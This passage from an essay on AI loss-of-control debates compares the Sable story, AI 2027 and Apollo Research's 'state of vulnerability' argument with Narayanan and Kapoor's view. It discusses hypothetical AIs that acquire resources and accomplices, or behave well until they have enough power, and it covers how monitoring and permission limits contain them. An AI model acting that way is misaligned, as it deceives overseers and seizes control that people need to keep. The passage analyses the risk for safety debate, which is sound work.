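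The distinction is sound, and the Sable story passes over it quickly when a model with nothing acquires money, chips and accomplices within weeks. *AI 2027* is less vulnerable to this criticism because people willingly grant nearly all the access in its last column. Agent-5 also passes the test Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, since it proves itself in one job after another and people trust it more after each success. Gradual promotion, which exposes incompetent systems, may not expose a competent one that behaves well until it has what it needs.

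Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, develop this reply without relying on a story. They argue that economic and strategic pressure will lead people to give capable AI power by using it in more important settings, with more tools and broader permissions. Unless people manage this carefully, society will probably reach what they call a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems already have enough resources, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control, or could get them without help, and only a trigger is missing.

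Stix and colleagues count ordinary malfunctions as well as misalignment among the possible triggers for a loss of control, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. They sort outcomes by how serious and lasting they are. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, a "bounded" loss of control does severe damage that people can still stop, though with great difficulty, and a "strict" one ends in human extinction. A malfunction seems much more likely to cause one of the first two, since it would not adapt to people's attempts to stop it.

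Stix and colleagues think a society in a state of vulnerability would very likely face a loss-of-control threat eventually. If the chance of a disastrous trigger were 1% a year, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of getting through a century without one would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. Society would have to contain the danger indefinitely through testing, monitoring, limits on permissions and emergency plans. Stix and colleagues do not estimate how likely any particular disaster is, and their argument depends on competitive pressure continuing to outweigh caution, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute.

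The two sides differ less over what to do. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written with Narayanan and Kapoor. In it, both sides agreed that nobody should yet let AI control critical systems. They still dispute whether companies and governments would stick to that with a rival close behind. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's committee has the authority to stop using Agent-4, but only four of its ten members vote to do so.
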